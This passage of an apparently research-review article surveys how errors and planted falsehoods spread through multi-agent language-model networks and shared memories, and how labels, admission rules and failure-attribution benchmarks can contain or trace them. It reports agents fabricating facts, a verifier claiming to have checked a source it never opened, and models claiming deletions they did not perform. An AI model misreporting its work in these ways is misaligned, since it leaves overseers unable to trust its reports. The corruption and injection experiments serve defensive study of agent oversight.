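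If three agents each get their part of a task wrong 10 per cent of the time, the task fails 27.1 per cent of the time without a check. A coordinator that catches three in four errors reduces this to 7.3 per cent, which is below the 10 per cent error rate for a single part.

The benefit depends on what the coordinator can see. In the restaurant example, a manager agent that received the original quotes as well as the recommendation could notice that one price was per crate. Like the reliability calculations for majority votes, the model assumes independent errors. A coordinator that looks for inconsistencies would miss a mistake that all the subagents share.

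The coordinator also has to read every report, so its reading load grows with each subagent while its context window stays the same size. Even with three subagents, the centralised team needed almost four times as many turns as one agent. Kim and colleagues also tested teams of mixed strong and weak models on the web-search task. Teams with a weak coordinator and strong subagents scored 1 to 14 percentage points below all-strong teams, while teams with a strong coordinator and weak subagents scored 6 to 19 points below. The quality of what reaches the coordinator seems to matter more than the coordinator's ability, at least when nobody is trying to corrupt the coordinator.

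A corrupted coordinator is far more damaging than a corrupted worker. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) planted errors in networks built with LangGraph, a common toolkit for connecting agents. An error planted in the coordinator reached the whole network. An error planted in a worker reached only 9.7 per cent of it, because it could spread only if the coordinator adopted it. The coordinator can therefore stop workers' errors from spreading, but the simple model above has no agent that checks the coordinator's own errors.

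### What sparse and dense networks do with right and wrong answers

Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Information Propagation Effects of Communication Topologies in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, tested networks of six GPT-3.5 agents on multiple-choice questions from many school and university subjects. For 500 questions that the network had answered correctly, they changed one agent's instructions so that it gave a wrong answer. For another 500 that the network had got wrong, they gave one agent the right answer. In both tests, they varied the links from a chain, where each agent reads only the one before it, to a full network, where each reads all the agents that have already answered.

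Their score counts how often the change to one agent reverses the final result, and divides each agent's contribution by the square root of its number of links. The score for wrong answers was up to 19 per cent lower in the chain than in the full network, and the score for right answers was 10.5 per cent higher in the full network than in the chain. The division shrinks both differences, because each agent has five links in the full network and at most two in the chain. Without it, a wrong answer overturned the result at least 1.9 times as often in the full network as in the chain, and a right answer at least 1.7 times as often. Dense links spread both right and wrong answers further, and accuracy was highest at an intermediate density.

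The differences in accuracy were modest. In a later comparison with GPT-4o across six benchmarks, chains averaged 84.5 per cent, full networks 82.2 per cent and random networks 85.3 per cent. Shen and colleagues reached 91.4 per cent with a program that chooses the links between agents for each question. *Graph-Mediated Large Language Model Systems in the Agentic Era* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists several such programs, which route messages or remove links. But Shen and colleagues found that the networks produced by two earlier programs of this kind did no better than random networks of moderate density.

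A newer experiment, *Corrupting Ties* (Chataigner, Arzaghi and colleagues, 2026), seems to contradict the finding about dense networks. It compared five topologies on three yes-or-no predictions: whether a person earns more than $50,000, whether a defendant will reoffend and whether a patient will return to hospital. It replaced selected agents' answers with prepared biased ones and compared each run with the same run without the replacement. Agents' decisions changed most often in chains and rings, and least often in fully and nearly fully connected networks. In a star, a biased answer had more effect at the centre than at the edge.

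The two experiments differ in how they introduced errors and what they measured. Shen and colleagues altered an agent's instructions so that it repeated the error in every round, and they measured changes in the final result. Chataigner and colleagues replaced an agent's answer in chosen rounds, let it respond normally afterwards, and measured changes in the other agents' decisions. In a chain, the next agent reads only the biased answer, whereas in a fully connected network of five, each of the other agents reads it alongside three others. Agents in a dense network may therefore outvote a single error but adopt one that an agent keeps repeating. Nobody has tested this explanation by introducing both kinds of error in the same network.

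Shen and colleagues' own results are also a reason not to treat chains as safe. In another test, they attacked one agent with hostile instructions, and accuracy in simple structures such as chains and trees fell by up to 11.8 per cent.

Some tasks need a densely connected network. *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance* (2026) tested agents that had to coordinate through messages alone, with the model, prompts and number of rounds held constant. Only the fully connected network reached agreement consistently. The paper also notes that even a star network, which has few links, can expose the state of the whole network to every agent if the agents share an environment.

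Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, studied agreement in far larger networks, of 1,000 to 100,000 agents. In their game, pairs of agents meet repeatedly and try to choose the same one of two words, and each agent remembers its last five meetings. The agents were simulations that drew their choices from probabilities measured in four language models. With one of the models and 10,000 agents, networks where each agent had four contacts took between 1.3 and 12.2 times as long to agree as a fully connected network, where each agent had 9,999. The ratio depended on the pair of words. With 16 contacts, agreement took at most 1.8 times as long, and with 256 contacts at most 1.05 times. One of the other models showed no such consistent pattern.

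Passaro and colleagues then added agents that always insisted on the losing word. In the network with the most pronounced hubs, the median share of these agents needed to overturn the established word was 3 per cent if they were placed at the hubs, 16 per cent if they were placed at random and 35 per cent if they were placed at the least connected points. For most models, the established word was also easier to overturn in these networks than in fully connected ones, so a test in which every agent can meet every other may overstate how stable a real network is.

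### Where added agents stop helping

Early results encouraged the use of large teams. Qian, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Large Language Model-based Multi-Agent Collaboration*, connected more than a thousand agents in networks without loops. As agents were added, performance followed a logistic curve, rising slowly, then faster, then leveling off. Irregular networks did better than regular ones. According to *A Survey on Test-Time Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025), the tests covered knowledge questions, short programs and software generation. In tasks like these, agents can improve a draft by commenting on it in turn, without having to track an environment that other agents are changing.

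Kim and colleagues found earlier limits on tasks that require action. They varied the team from one to nine agents with two models. The older Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents, while decentralised teams running the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro peaked sooner. The number of turns, T, grew faster than the number of agents, n, roughly as

T = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724

The formula gives about 157 turns for ten agents, so a budget of 4,800 tokens leaves about 31 tokens per turn, compared with 667 for a single agent. Much of the hard ceiling that Kim and colleagues describe beyond three or four agents follows from this fixed budget. A developer who pays for ten agents will usually let them use more tokens than one agent.

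Other work from 2026 puts the turning point in a similar range without relying on that budget. Li and Gu (2026), in *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, had copies of one model work in sequence and saw diminishing returns and then a decline. For teams that build web applications, *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that token use per agent is lowest at about eight agents and then rises. This result only measures token use, so it doesn't show that the applications get worse.

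Losses can be steep in larger groups. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) describes a test in which agents lose nothing by helping each other. Doubling the group from 10 agents to 20 cut each agent's efficiency from 44.6 to 18.4 per cent for OpenAI's o3 and from 95.1 to 30.3 per cent for GPT-5 mini, though total output still rose for the more competent models. *Silo-Bench* (2026) tested groups of 2 to 100 agents and found that the models mostly failed to coordinate in groups of 50 or 100. It ran each configuration only once, so small differences between group sizes mean little.

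Agents that run on the same model also have less to add to one another. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) proposes a scaling law for how many agents in a team contribute independent evidence. The law has two parameters, which can be estimated from a small pilot. One of them shows whether more agents will keep adding evidence or reach a hard ceiling. Correlated errors can produce such a ceiling. If the errors of any two agents have a correlation of r, a standard statistical formula shows that n agents are equivalent to n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. With r = 0.2, ten agents are equivalent to 3.6 independent ones, a hundred are equivalent to 4.8, and no number is equivalent to more than five. This limit would remain even if messages had no overhead and every agent read them perfectly. Only more varied agents or information could raise it.

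### The cost of reading everything

Most of the tokens used for coordination go to reading. Suppose each agent writes 500 tokens and every other agent reads them. Ten agents then read 45,000 tokens in total, and a hundred read 4.95 million, 110 times as many. If each of the hundred reads only 16 others, the total is 800,000.

*Phase-Scheduled Multi-Agent Systems for Token-Efficient Coordination* (2026) reports that, in working systems, teams of five agents that review program code used 42,000 to 71,000 tokens per run, and that 29 to 38 per cent of those tokens were context that agents read but did not act on. Kim and colleagues report that a single agent achieved about three times as many successes per token as a centralised team. This is hard to reconcile with equal token budgets and nearly equal success rates, so the budget probably left out some of the text used for coordination.

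If reading is the main burden on agents, limiting it should let a network grow. In *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (2026), agents publish findings to a common store and read only a small amount from it. With a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, performance on BrowseComp-Plus kept improving up to 128 agents, while the comparison designs showed shrinking or negative gains. The paper attributes their weaker results to unlimited reading. *MACRO-LLM* (2026) gives each agent a summary of the group's behaviour instead of every message. When the researchers enlarged a simulated fleet from 8 members to 32, the cost per agent stayed between $17.18 and $18.33 per episode, and coordination did not get worse.

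Li and Gu's results complicate this explanation, since they attribute their teams' decline to coordination itself and not only to long contexts. The tasks also differ. Agents that search for documents can work separately and pool what they find, whereas Minecraft crafting has to happen in order. Still, the peak at seven or eight agents can't be a general limit if a network with restricted reading improves up to 128 agents. *Predicting the scale limits of social mechanisms in agent societies* (2026) makes the same point for simulated societies. Adding agents there also changed who met whom and what information stayed visible. Changing one of these features reversed the effect of adding agents, even though the agents and their rule stayed the same.

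### Stronger models, longer tasks and human overseers

The models in these experiments range from GPT-3.5 to systems released in 2025 and early 2026, well behind the best models of late 2026. Kim and colleagues checked their regression on three newer models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash, using the web-search task. The regression predicted that the hybrid design would do best with all three, solving 56 per cent of tasks. Hybrid teams actually solved 39 to 44 per cent, and centralised or decentralised teams did best. Independent agents had done worse than one agent on this task in the main experiment, but they did slightly better with both Gemini models. The warning about too much coordination still applied to the newer models, but the ranking of the simpler designs changed.

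More capable models may not correct each other more often. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) reports that large models reached near-total consensus with almost no correction of errors, while small models kept more independence. It attributes this to stronger models giving more persuasive reasons, which make the next agent more likely to defer. This is a position paper, and its claim needs testing on current models, since a model that argues better may also be better at spotting a bad argument.

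Repeating a comparison of 260 configurations for every new model would take a lot of computing. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (2026) describes a method that needs fewer runs, similar to Baumann and Starnini's work on cascades. Researchers measure how each agent responds to errors in its input, then combine the measurements according to the network's structure. Across several models and workflows, the method identified which networks spread errors more strongly than others. Developers would need to repeat the measurements whenever they changed the model, but would not have to run every possible network again.

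Task length is harder to correct for. Attempts in Kim and colleagues' study used a few thousand tokens, and teams met for at most five rounds. An agent that works for days can act on an old error long after the source of the error has gone, and it has more chances to find new channels. Short runs with fixed links can't show how often either happens.

Kim, Shen and Passaro and their colleagues measured accuracy, agreement or cost, but none of them had a person try to follow or stop a run. The turn counts give a rough idea of the work of following one. Someone reviewing 100 tasks would have to read 720 turns from a single agent, 2,770 from a centralised team and 4,430 from a hybrid team, for about the same number of correct results.

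Designs that perform well at scale may also leave fewer records for a person to check. The network that improved up to 128 agents never assigns tasks, and its agents increasingly answer by combining evidence that others found. Its performance barely drops when one agent returns only error messages, because the others keep working. But when the network misses a fact, no assignment shows which agent should have found it. The test also did not include an agent that publishes false findings, which the others could build on.

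Final results can also hide this influence. Chataigner and colleagues found that when a biased answer changed the agents' answers, the combined decision often stayed the same. Many decisions could also change with little effect on overall measures of fairness, because changes in opposite directions offset each other. To detect this influence, an auditor would need each agent's answers from every round and a comparison run without the biased answer.

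## Controlled experiments on shared memory and the tracking of sources

In most of the networks that Kim, Shen and their colleagues tested, an agent's influence ended with the run. Shared memory lets that influence continue, because entries remain after the agents that wrote them have finished. Examples include the message board that OpenAI's agents built in 2026 and a public wiki that agents edit.

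Entries also lose their sources as agents rework them. *Forget the Lineage* (2026) describes the usual cycle, in which software retrieves entries related to a new message and shows both to a model, which writes new facts, updates or summaries. The software later retrieves these too, so agents write memories from earlier memories. In one test, a model wrote 967 such entries from 2,795 turns of conversation. In the restaurant, "this supplier delivers before six" might become "morning deliveries are reliable", and a later reader could not tell that the second entry rests on a single supplier.

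### From blackboards to agents with a common store

The design comes from the blackboard systems of the 1970s and 1980s. In Hearsay-II, a speech-understanding program, specialist modules monitored a shared data structure, the blackboard, and added partial solutions when they could. A control mechanism selected which module would run next. Other programs used the same design to interpret sonar signals.

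*LLM-Based Multi-Agent Blackboard System for Information Discovery in Data Science* (Salemi, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) adapted the blackboard to language models. The agents had to find the right files in a large collection and write a program that used them to answer a question. Some helper agents each studied one group of files in advance, and another could search the web. The main agent posted a request on the blackboard, and each helper decided whether to respond. In the comparison design, a central coordinator assigned work to the same kinds of helpers by name, so it had to guess which of them held the relevant files.

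The blackboard did better with all four models. The average share of tasks solved across three benchmarks rose from 27.6 to 31.4 per cent with Claude 4 Opus, from 24.0 to 28.5 with Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 14.5 to 16.5 with Gemini 2.5 Flash, and from 5.0 to 7.9 with Qwen3-Coder. On a sample of 50 questions, the blackboard took about as long as the coordinator but cost 1.8 times as much, so some of the gain may come from more helpers working on each request.

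Salemi and colleagues report that the advantage grew with the size of the collection, with a relative improvement of 211 per cent for the largest, which has 1,556 astronomy files. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the score rose from 8.5 to 18.0 per cent. That is an improvement of 112 per cent, and the reported 211 per cent seems to be the ratio of the two scores. The set has only 12 questions, so the gain amounts to about one more correct answer.

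None of the paper's main experiments planted a wrong entry, and the design would have limited the damage from one. Every helper could read the requests, but replies had a broadcast reach of one because they went to a separate board that only the main agent could read. Salemi and colleagues kept the replies separate so that helpers would not influence one another.

### What agents do with a wrong entry

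*A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied wrong entries directly. Six agents received invented evidence, some of it false, and proposed claims for a common store over six rounds. A separate agent then answered a question using only the store. Li and colleagues ran 100 set-ups with each of four models: the July 2026 frontier model Claude Opus 5 and three small open models.

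When the store held one false claim and no competing true claim, the reader repeated the false claim in 97 to 99 per cent of tests, depending on the model. When the store also held a true claim, the reader gave only the false answer in 15 per cent of 160 tests and both answers in another 29 per cent. The models differed more in this case, with the false claim appearing in 60 per cent of answers from Qwen3.5-9B but only 16 per cent of those from Claude Opus 5. All these tests used one type of scenario, in which an authoritative confirmation arrived later, so they may overstate how much a competing claim protects the reader.

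The reader also had no other source to check the store against, and its general knowledge could not help because the content was invented. An agent that can search the web or ask the original writer might catch some of these errors. The tests do show that a capable model won't correct errors in a store that lacks the information needed to correct them.

Reading the store also made the agents appear to agree more. Claude Opus 5 agents proposed 8.3 claims per run when they could read the store and 2.2 when they could not, but they wrote almost the same number of false claims over 60 runs, 28 with access and 27 without. The agents mostly added to claims already there. Counting these additions as independent votes would greatly overstate how much support the evidence provided.

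The order in which claims arrived could also change the store's contents. Li and colleagues swapped the order of two claims in ten pairs of runs, using a rule that admitted every claim. The swap changed the number of true or false entries in none of the pairs with Qwen3.5-9B, six with Gemma-3-12B and all ten with Llama-3.1-8B. Predicting what a store will contain can therefore require knowing who wrote first, as well as what each agent saw.

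### Rules for admitting claims

An obvious remedy is to check claims before they enter the store. The table gives the lowest and highest results across the four models. The last two columns show how often the reader gave a false answer and how often it gave the true answer when the scenario had one.

| Rule for admitting a claim | False claims admitted | True claims admitted | False answers | True answers |
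|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admit everything | 100% | 100% | 32–47% | 65–77% |
| A cited source supports it and nothing visible contradicts it | 11–100% | 10–96% | 34–45% | 62–77% |
| A language model judges it | 33–100% | 32–100% | 19–45% | 40–78% |
| An authoritative type of source supports it | 12–16% | 13–48% | 6–9% | 58–65% |
| Two independent sources support it | 12–31% | 5–13% | 11–18% | 17% |

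The rule that required two independent sources rejected true claims more often than false ones, because most true claims had only one source. The rule based on source type did best, but mainly where the scenario supplied an authoritative source. In scenarios that required agents to combine background facts with later information, it led to no correct answers. It also depends on accurate source types. The rule always blocked a reworded copy of a false claim when the copy was labelled as web text, but when it was labelled as an official register, it produced false answers in 70 per cent of runs.

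Li and colleagues also tested how much the two-source rule would improve if it had a perfect record of which source had copied which. The rule then refused every copied claim, true or false, even if reworded. But a complete source record can establish only that two reports are independent, not that either is correct. When two independent sources supported a claim, the rule admitted it in 95 per cent of runs if it was false and in 90 per cent if it was true.

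### Withdrawing an entry and everything derived from it

None of the admission rules could remove a claim later, so all 1,695 false claims that they let in stayed in the store. Deleting a claim would still leave the entries that agents wrote from it. *MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested six existing memory systems by deleting or correcting source entries, or by changing the tools that stored procedures relied on. The systems kept 69.8 to 94.3 per cent of the affected entries in use, and between 92.4 and 99.7 per cent of later runs of actions still drew on invalid information.

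Their own method needs a graph with a link from each entry to every entry that an agent derived from it. When a source becomes invalid, the program follows the links and withdraws all the affected entries. It then tries to rebuild them from sources that are still valid, and restores an entry only if it passes a check and everything it depends on has been repaired. If the restaurant's supplier started delivering at nine, the program would withdraw the line about deliveries before six, the week's delivery plan and the staff rota derived from the plan. It could restore the rota only after it had a valid plan.

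When the links were complete, no invalid entry stayed in use, which follows from the definition because the program withdraws everything it can reach. The amount of useful memory the network loses is more informative. On a benchmark of tool use, the method restored 22.4 per cent of the potentially repairable entries after a deletion and 45.1 per cent after a correction. On a benchmark of long tasks, it restored only 5.1 and 33.1 per cent, respectively. Attempting every repair would have restored slightly more, but the method did 57 to 76 per cent as much work as that would have required.

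Missing links weaken the guarantee quickly. If the software has a 90 per cent chance of recording each derivation, it can trace a complete chain of four derivations only 66 per cent of the time (0.9⁴). Zhao and colleagues did not test incomplete records or several agents writing at once.

*Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (Ohrimenko, 2026) found that models failed to delete information on request even when they claimed to have done so, so an agent's report that it has forgotten something is not reliable evidence that it has. Removing only the messages that matched the request also wasn't enough, because later messages repeated their content.

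### Labels that follow the information

Information-flow control, a method from computer security, attaches a warning label to information and keeps it attached as the information moves. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) traces the use of such labels to Dorothy Denning's 1976 work. Her labels form a lattice, meaning that they are ordered by restrictiveness and any two have a join, the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as both. Anything a program computes from several inputs takes the join of their labels.

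A label can have two parts, one for secrecy (public or secret) and one for reliability (trusted or untrusted). A summary of a trusted, secret entry and an untrusted, public one is labeled secret and untrusted. Labels can also list the people or agents who may read a file and those who could have written to it. If the manager and the purchasing agent may read one file, and the manager and the accountant may read another, only the manager may read a text that draws on both. The label on that text lists everyone who could have written to either file.

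Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, applied this to single agents. Nobody can say exactly which parts of its context a model used, so the model's output takes the join of all the labels in the context. Data that a tool writes to a store also takes the joined label, so later readers receive the label with the data. Before each tool call, an ordinary program checks the labels and can refuse the call, such as a payment that untrusted text may have influenced the agent to make.

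An agent that reads one untrusted email would then lose access to many of its tools. The researchers' system, FIDES, reduces this problem by storing untrusted text in a variable. The agent can pass the variable to a tool without reading the text, or have a separate model with no tools extract something from it. If that model can answer only yes or no, a policy may allow the answer, since it carries one bit of untrusted information.

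Costa and colleagues measured the loss in task completion on 97 simulated tasks with GPT-4o. The table shows the percentage of tasks each design completed when nobody was attacking it. The averages give the four environments equal weight.

| Design | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 | 84.3 |
| Ordinary agent, label checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 | 41.9 |
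| FIDES, no checks | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 | 60.6 |
| FIDES, label checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 | 50.0 |

Adding label checks to an ordinary agent halved the number of completed tasks. FIDES recovered about eight points of the loss, but still completed far fewer tasks than an agent without checks. The checks blocked many banking tasks by design, because those tasks told the agent to read an untrusted file and follow its instructions. With o1, a stronger model, FIDES completed 16 points more tasks than the ordinary agent with checks, so part of the loss came from GPT-4o's trouble with the variables, and current models may lose less. The checks stopped every attack in the benchmark that would have broken the policy, and the same approach could limit the harm if someone deliberately contaminated a shared store.

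### When nearly every summary carries the warning

Agents keep combining entries in a shared store, and the join rule can only make labels more restrictive. If 2 per cent of entries are unreliable and an agent summarises 50 independent entries, the probability that all 50 are reliable is 0.98⁵⁰, or 36.4 per cent. The other 63.6 per cent of such summaries draw on at least one unreliable entry and are labelled "untrusted".

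If other agents each combine five of these summaries, with no overlap in the original entries, each new summary rests on 250 entries. The probability that all 250 are reliable is 0.98²⁵⁰, or 0.6 per cent. With 50 summaries instead of five, fewer than one new summary in 10²¹ would avoid the label.

The label marks possible errors, and most errors may not survive summarising. Suppose each unreliable entry contains one error, which has a one-in-ten chance of surviving each round.

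| Stage | Original entries behind each text | Labelled untrusted | Containing an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original entries | 1 | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| First summaries | 50 | 63.6% | 9.5% |
| Second summaries | 250 | 99.4% | 4.9% |

At first, the label identifies exactly the entries with errors. After one round, 15 per cent of the labelled summaries contain an error, and none of the others do. After two rounds, 4.9 per cent of the labelled summaries contain an error, the same rate as for all summaries, so the label no longer helps in deciding what to check. A policy that blocks payments based on untrusted text would block nearly all payments, and people would probably start to approve exceptions without checking them.

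These percentages don't depend on the number of agents. Whether 10 agents or 1,000 each summarise 50 entries, about 64 per cent of the summaries take the label. But 1,000 agents produce about 636 labelled summaries to correct, while 10 agents produce about 6. The labels spread more slowly if summaries draw on the same entries, because a second summary of the same material adds no new source of error.

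Labels that list possible writers become uninformative in a similar way. If 100 agents contribute equally to the store, the label on a summary of 50 entries lists about 40 agents as possible sources, and the label on a summary of 250 entries lists about 92. The second list would be of little help to an investigator trying to find out which agent introduced an error.

Developers can slow this down by tracking influence more precisely. Costa and colleagues describe a method that identifies the inputs that affected a model's answer and regenerates the answer from those inputs alone, which can justify a less restrictive label. People can also check entries and mark them as trusted. However, they would have to reduce the share of unreliable entries from 2 to about 0.2 per cent to keep the labelled share of first summaries below 10 per cent.

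### What access rules, expiry and source records cost

Restricting who may write to a store keeps some errors out, but slows agents down and can exclude useful facts. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MemTX*, propose a less drastic approach in which every write starts as a draft. The software checks the writer's confidence, the entry's dates, conflicts with other entries and the state of the entry's sources before committing it. While another agent's recent draft is pending, an agent can't take an irreversible step such as paying a refund. This approach also helps with simultaneous writes. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agent memory, points out that these can leave agents working from outdated versions, even if every writer had permission.

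MemTX came first with four of the five models and tied for first with the strongest. It was the only method that led to no harmful actions with any model. The result needs independent confirmation because MemTX's developers wrote the 90 main test cases around the failures it addresses. The tests with language models also used only the weaker of MemTX's two rules for irreversible actions.

Separate stores limit how many agents an entry can reach. If 1,200 agents are split evenly into 12 teams with a store each, an entry can reach 99 other agents instead of 1,199. But one team may not learn what another has found. In the extreme case in the admission experiments, a store that admitted nothing led to no false answers but also no true ones. Separation also fails if an agent paraphrases a private entry into a common store. MemTX blocks this when it can identify the source, because a derived entry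 inherits the restrictions on the original. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) describes a commercial service that similarly combines limits on who can read entries with records of their versions and sources.

Expiry dates limit how long an unnoticed error can mislead readers. But if 2 per cent of entries are unreliable, deleting everything after 30 days removes 49 reliable entries for each unreliable one. A summary with its own 30-day limit can also keep an error in use for almost 60 days. If a summary of 50 entries of random ages instead takes the earliest of their expiry dates, it lasts about 14 hours on average.

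More selective removal depends on recognising what is out of date. In *Many Steps into One* (2026), rules based on simple counters left about half of the outdated memories in use at the end of the experiment, while a statistical test retired them about 60 times sooner. *StaleBench* (2026) tested a method in which a model rewrites or deletes old entries as new ones arrive. With glm-4.6 as the editor, a reader answered 98 per cent of questions correctly, but the editor had deleted 1.3 per cent of the facts entirely. When new entries used shortened names, the editor often failed to find the old ones, and the reader's score fell to 81.3 per cent.

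Source records let people withdraw an error and the entries derived from it without deleting everything of the same age. However, the records take up storage, and in the worked example, a person checking a second-round summary has 250 original entries to consider. The records are also incomplete when they rely on agents to report their sources. In the admission experiments, agents had instructions to declare any shared entry behind a claim, but the Qwen agents declared none for 78 claims. MemTX can repair only recorded derivations, and it can't undo a refund an agent has already paid.

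Keeping these records can also conflict with deletion. *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a system that excludes outdated versions of memories from normal retrieval but keeps them for audits. This suits an investigator who needs to see what an agent read before it acted, but not a person who wants private information erased. *Forget the Lineage* reports that the code of Mem0, a memory system for agents, copied the text of deleted memories into a history table. An operator who wants both accountability and erasure has to decide which records to keep, who may read them and when to destroy them.

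## Tests of whether a failure can be traced to an agent

Records support accountability only if someone can use them to find the cause of a failure. Failure attribution is the task of finding which agent, and which of its steps, caused a network to fail. The investigator works from a trace, the record of the agents' inputs, reasoning, messages and actions. Several benchmarks test how well language models do this by giving them traces of failed runs and comparing their answers with known or agreed causes.

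### Two rules for finding the decisive error

In most benchmarks, the task is to identify the decisive error, usually defined as the earliest action that, if corrected, would have turned failure into success. Suppose a guest with a nut allergy asks whether the restaurant's pesto is safe, and the owner passes the question to the agents.

| Step | Agent | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Orchestrator | Asks the researcher agent whether the pesto contains nuts |
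| 2 | Researcher | Fails to open the supplier's product page and invents an answer: "no nuts on the label" |
| 3 | Orchestrator | Sends the answer to the verifier, whose instructions are to check every claim against its source |
| 4 | Verifier | Replies "confirmed" without opening the page |
| 5 | Orchestrator | Tells the owner that the pesto is safe |

The pesto contains cashews. If the researcher had read the label and reported it correctly at step 2, the owner would have received the right answer. Correcting the verifier at step 4 would also have led to the right answer, but step 2 comes first, so under this definition the researcher made the decisive error.

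*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a different rule for its benchmark, TraceElephant, and traces a failure to the earliest step at which it becomes inevitable. The run could still have succeeded after step 2, because the verifier was supposed to catch invented facts, but no other agent was due to check the answer after step 4. The paper therefore assigns this kind of failure to the verifier, and it gives nearly the same case as its example.

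The formula for the rule leaves out the agents' roles and defines failure as inevitable at a step if every possible continuation from there fails. Taken literally, it would not identify the verifier, since the orchestrator might still have opened the product page at step 5. The annotators choose the verifier only because they also consider which agent was supposed to check. If the network had no verifier, the same fabrication at step 2 would be the decisive error. A developer who counts failures per agent under this rule learns which safeguards fail, but could overlook a researcher agent that regularly makes things up.

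### Accuracy on the same failed runs

The usual starting point is Who&When, a 2025 benchmark of 184 failed runs on research questions, described in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026). In 126 of the runs, a manager agent had assembled a team for the task. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-built system with an orchestrator and four specialists. People labeled each run with the responsible agent and the decisive step.

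Early results were poor. Chen and colleagues cite figures showing that GPT-4o, when it read a whole log at once, named the right agent in 51 to 54 per cent of cases and the right step in about 13 per cent. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) gives the benchmark's original step accuracies as 25.5 per cent for the generated teams and 8.8 per cent for Magentic-One.

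*Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bakish, Dudai and colleagues, 2026) compares later methods on the same runs. The table shows the accuracy of a selection of these methods, in per cent. None of them had access to the correct answer to the research question.

| Method | Model | Step, generated teams | Agent, generated teams | Step, Magentic-One | Agent, Magentic-One |
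|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once | Claude Opus 5 | 46.4 | 67.2 | 22.4 | 50.0 |
| One step at a time | Claude Opus 5 | 42.4 | 54.4 | 25.9 | 58.6 |
| Prompt for causal reasoning (A2P) | GPT-4o | 47.5 | 65.4 | 29.3 | 58.6 |
| Judge with separate evaluators (RAFFLES) | Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.6 | Not given | 22.4 | Not given |
| Fixed hierarchy of causes (CHIEF) | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 45.6 | 68.8 | 29.3 | 72.4 |
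| Adaptive influence graph | Claude Opus 5 | 55.2 | 71.2 | 29.3 | 63.8 |

Both newer models and better methods have raised accuracy. Claude Opus 5 reaches 46.4 per cent on the generated teams by only reading the whole log, but GPT-4o does about as well when prompted to work through possible causes and their effects.

Bakish and colleagues add an influence graph of the run. One agent builds it by grouping the steps and drawing a link wherever a later step reused something faulty from an earlier one. A second agent starts from a suspect step and follows the links backwards, checking each against the log, until no earlier step explains the error. For older models, a much simpler change, grouping consecutive steps by the same agent, brought most of the benefit. It raised Claude Sonnet 4's step accuracy from 20.6 to 48.4 per cent, but Claude Opus 5's by only 2.4 points.

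The differences between the best methods are small. The top result on the generated teams is 69 runs out of 125 (the model's content filter blocked one run), compared with 65 out of 126 for the previous best. On Magentic-One, three methods tie at 17 out of 58. Even the top method identifies the wrong agent in 36 of the 125 generated runs, which is too often to hold an agent's operator to account on that evidence alone.

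Bakish and colleagues also report that 84 per cent of their answers on the generated teams fall within three steps of the labelled step. That is a wide margin for these runs, which average only about ten model calls. In a ten-step run, a guess of step 5 is within three steps of seven of the ten possible answers. *Structural Baselines Matter* notes more generally that the position of the labelled step can inflate accuracy, and reports scores as the gain over a guess based on position.

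Failures are harder to trace in longer runs. Magentic-One's runs average almost 29 model calls, and the best step accuracy on them is about half that for the generated teams. The effect of having more agents is less clear. Magentic-One has only five, so identifying the responsible agent is much easier than it would be among the 1,200 agents on a common board.

A newer benchmark, *Who&When Pro*, has 12,326 failed runs and does not rely on human judgement for its labels. Its developers replayed a successful run exactly up to some step and then injected an error. They kept the run only if the error turned success into failure, as *ReCast* (2026) explains, so they know what caused each failure. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) uses only the 1,750 multi-agent text runs, because attribution is "nearly saturated" on single-agent runs. This suggests that having several agents makes attribution harder, though the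 two kinds of run may differ in other ways. An injected error may also be easier to spot than one an agent makes unprompted.

### What full traces add to messages

The logs in Who&When contain what the agents wrote, but not the full text each agent received. In the pesto case, such a log would show "confirmed" at step 4 but not what the orchestrator had sent at step 3. If the orchestrator forwarded only the researcher's sentence and the verifier had no web access, the verifier could not have checked the sentence, and the failure would be better attributed to the orchestrator. Chen and colleagues judge that in at least 21 per cent of the Who&When runs, developers can't reliably attribute the failure from outputs alone.

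TraceElephant therefore records inputs as well. It has 220 failed runs from three systems: Magentic-One, CaptainAgent (the software that built Who&When's generated teams), and a single coding agent with separate planning and tool-use components. A program between the agents and their models copied every request and reply. Each trace also includes metadata, such as the agents' instructions and the system's design. The table shows how GPT-4o performed when it could search the trace and was given the correct result of the task.

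| What the model could see | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 66% | 30% |
| No metadata | 57% | 23% |
| No inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |

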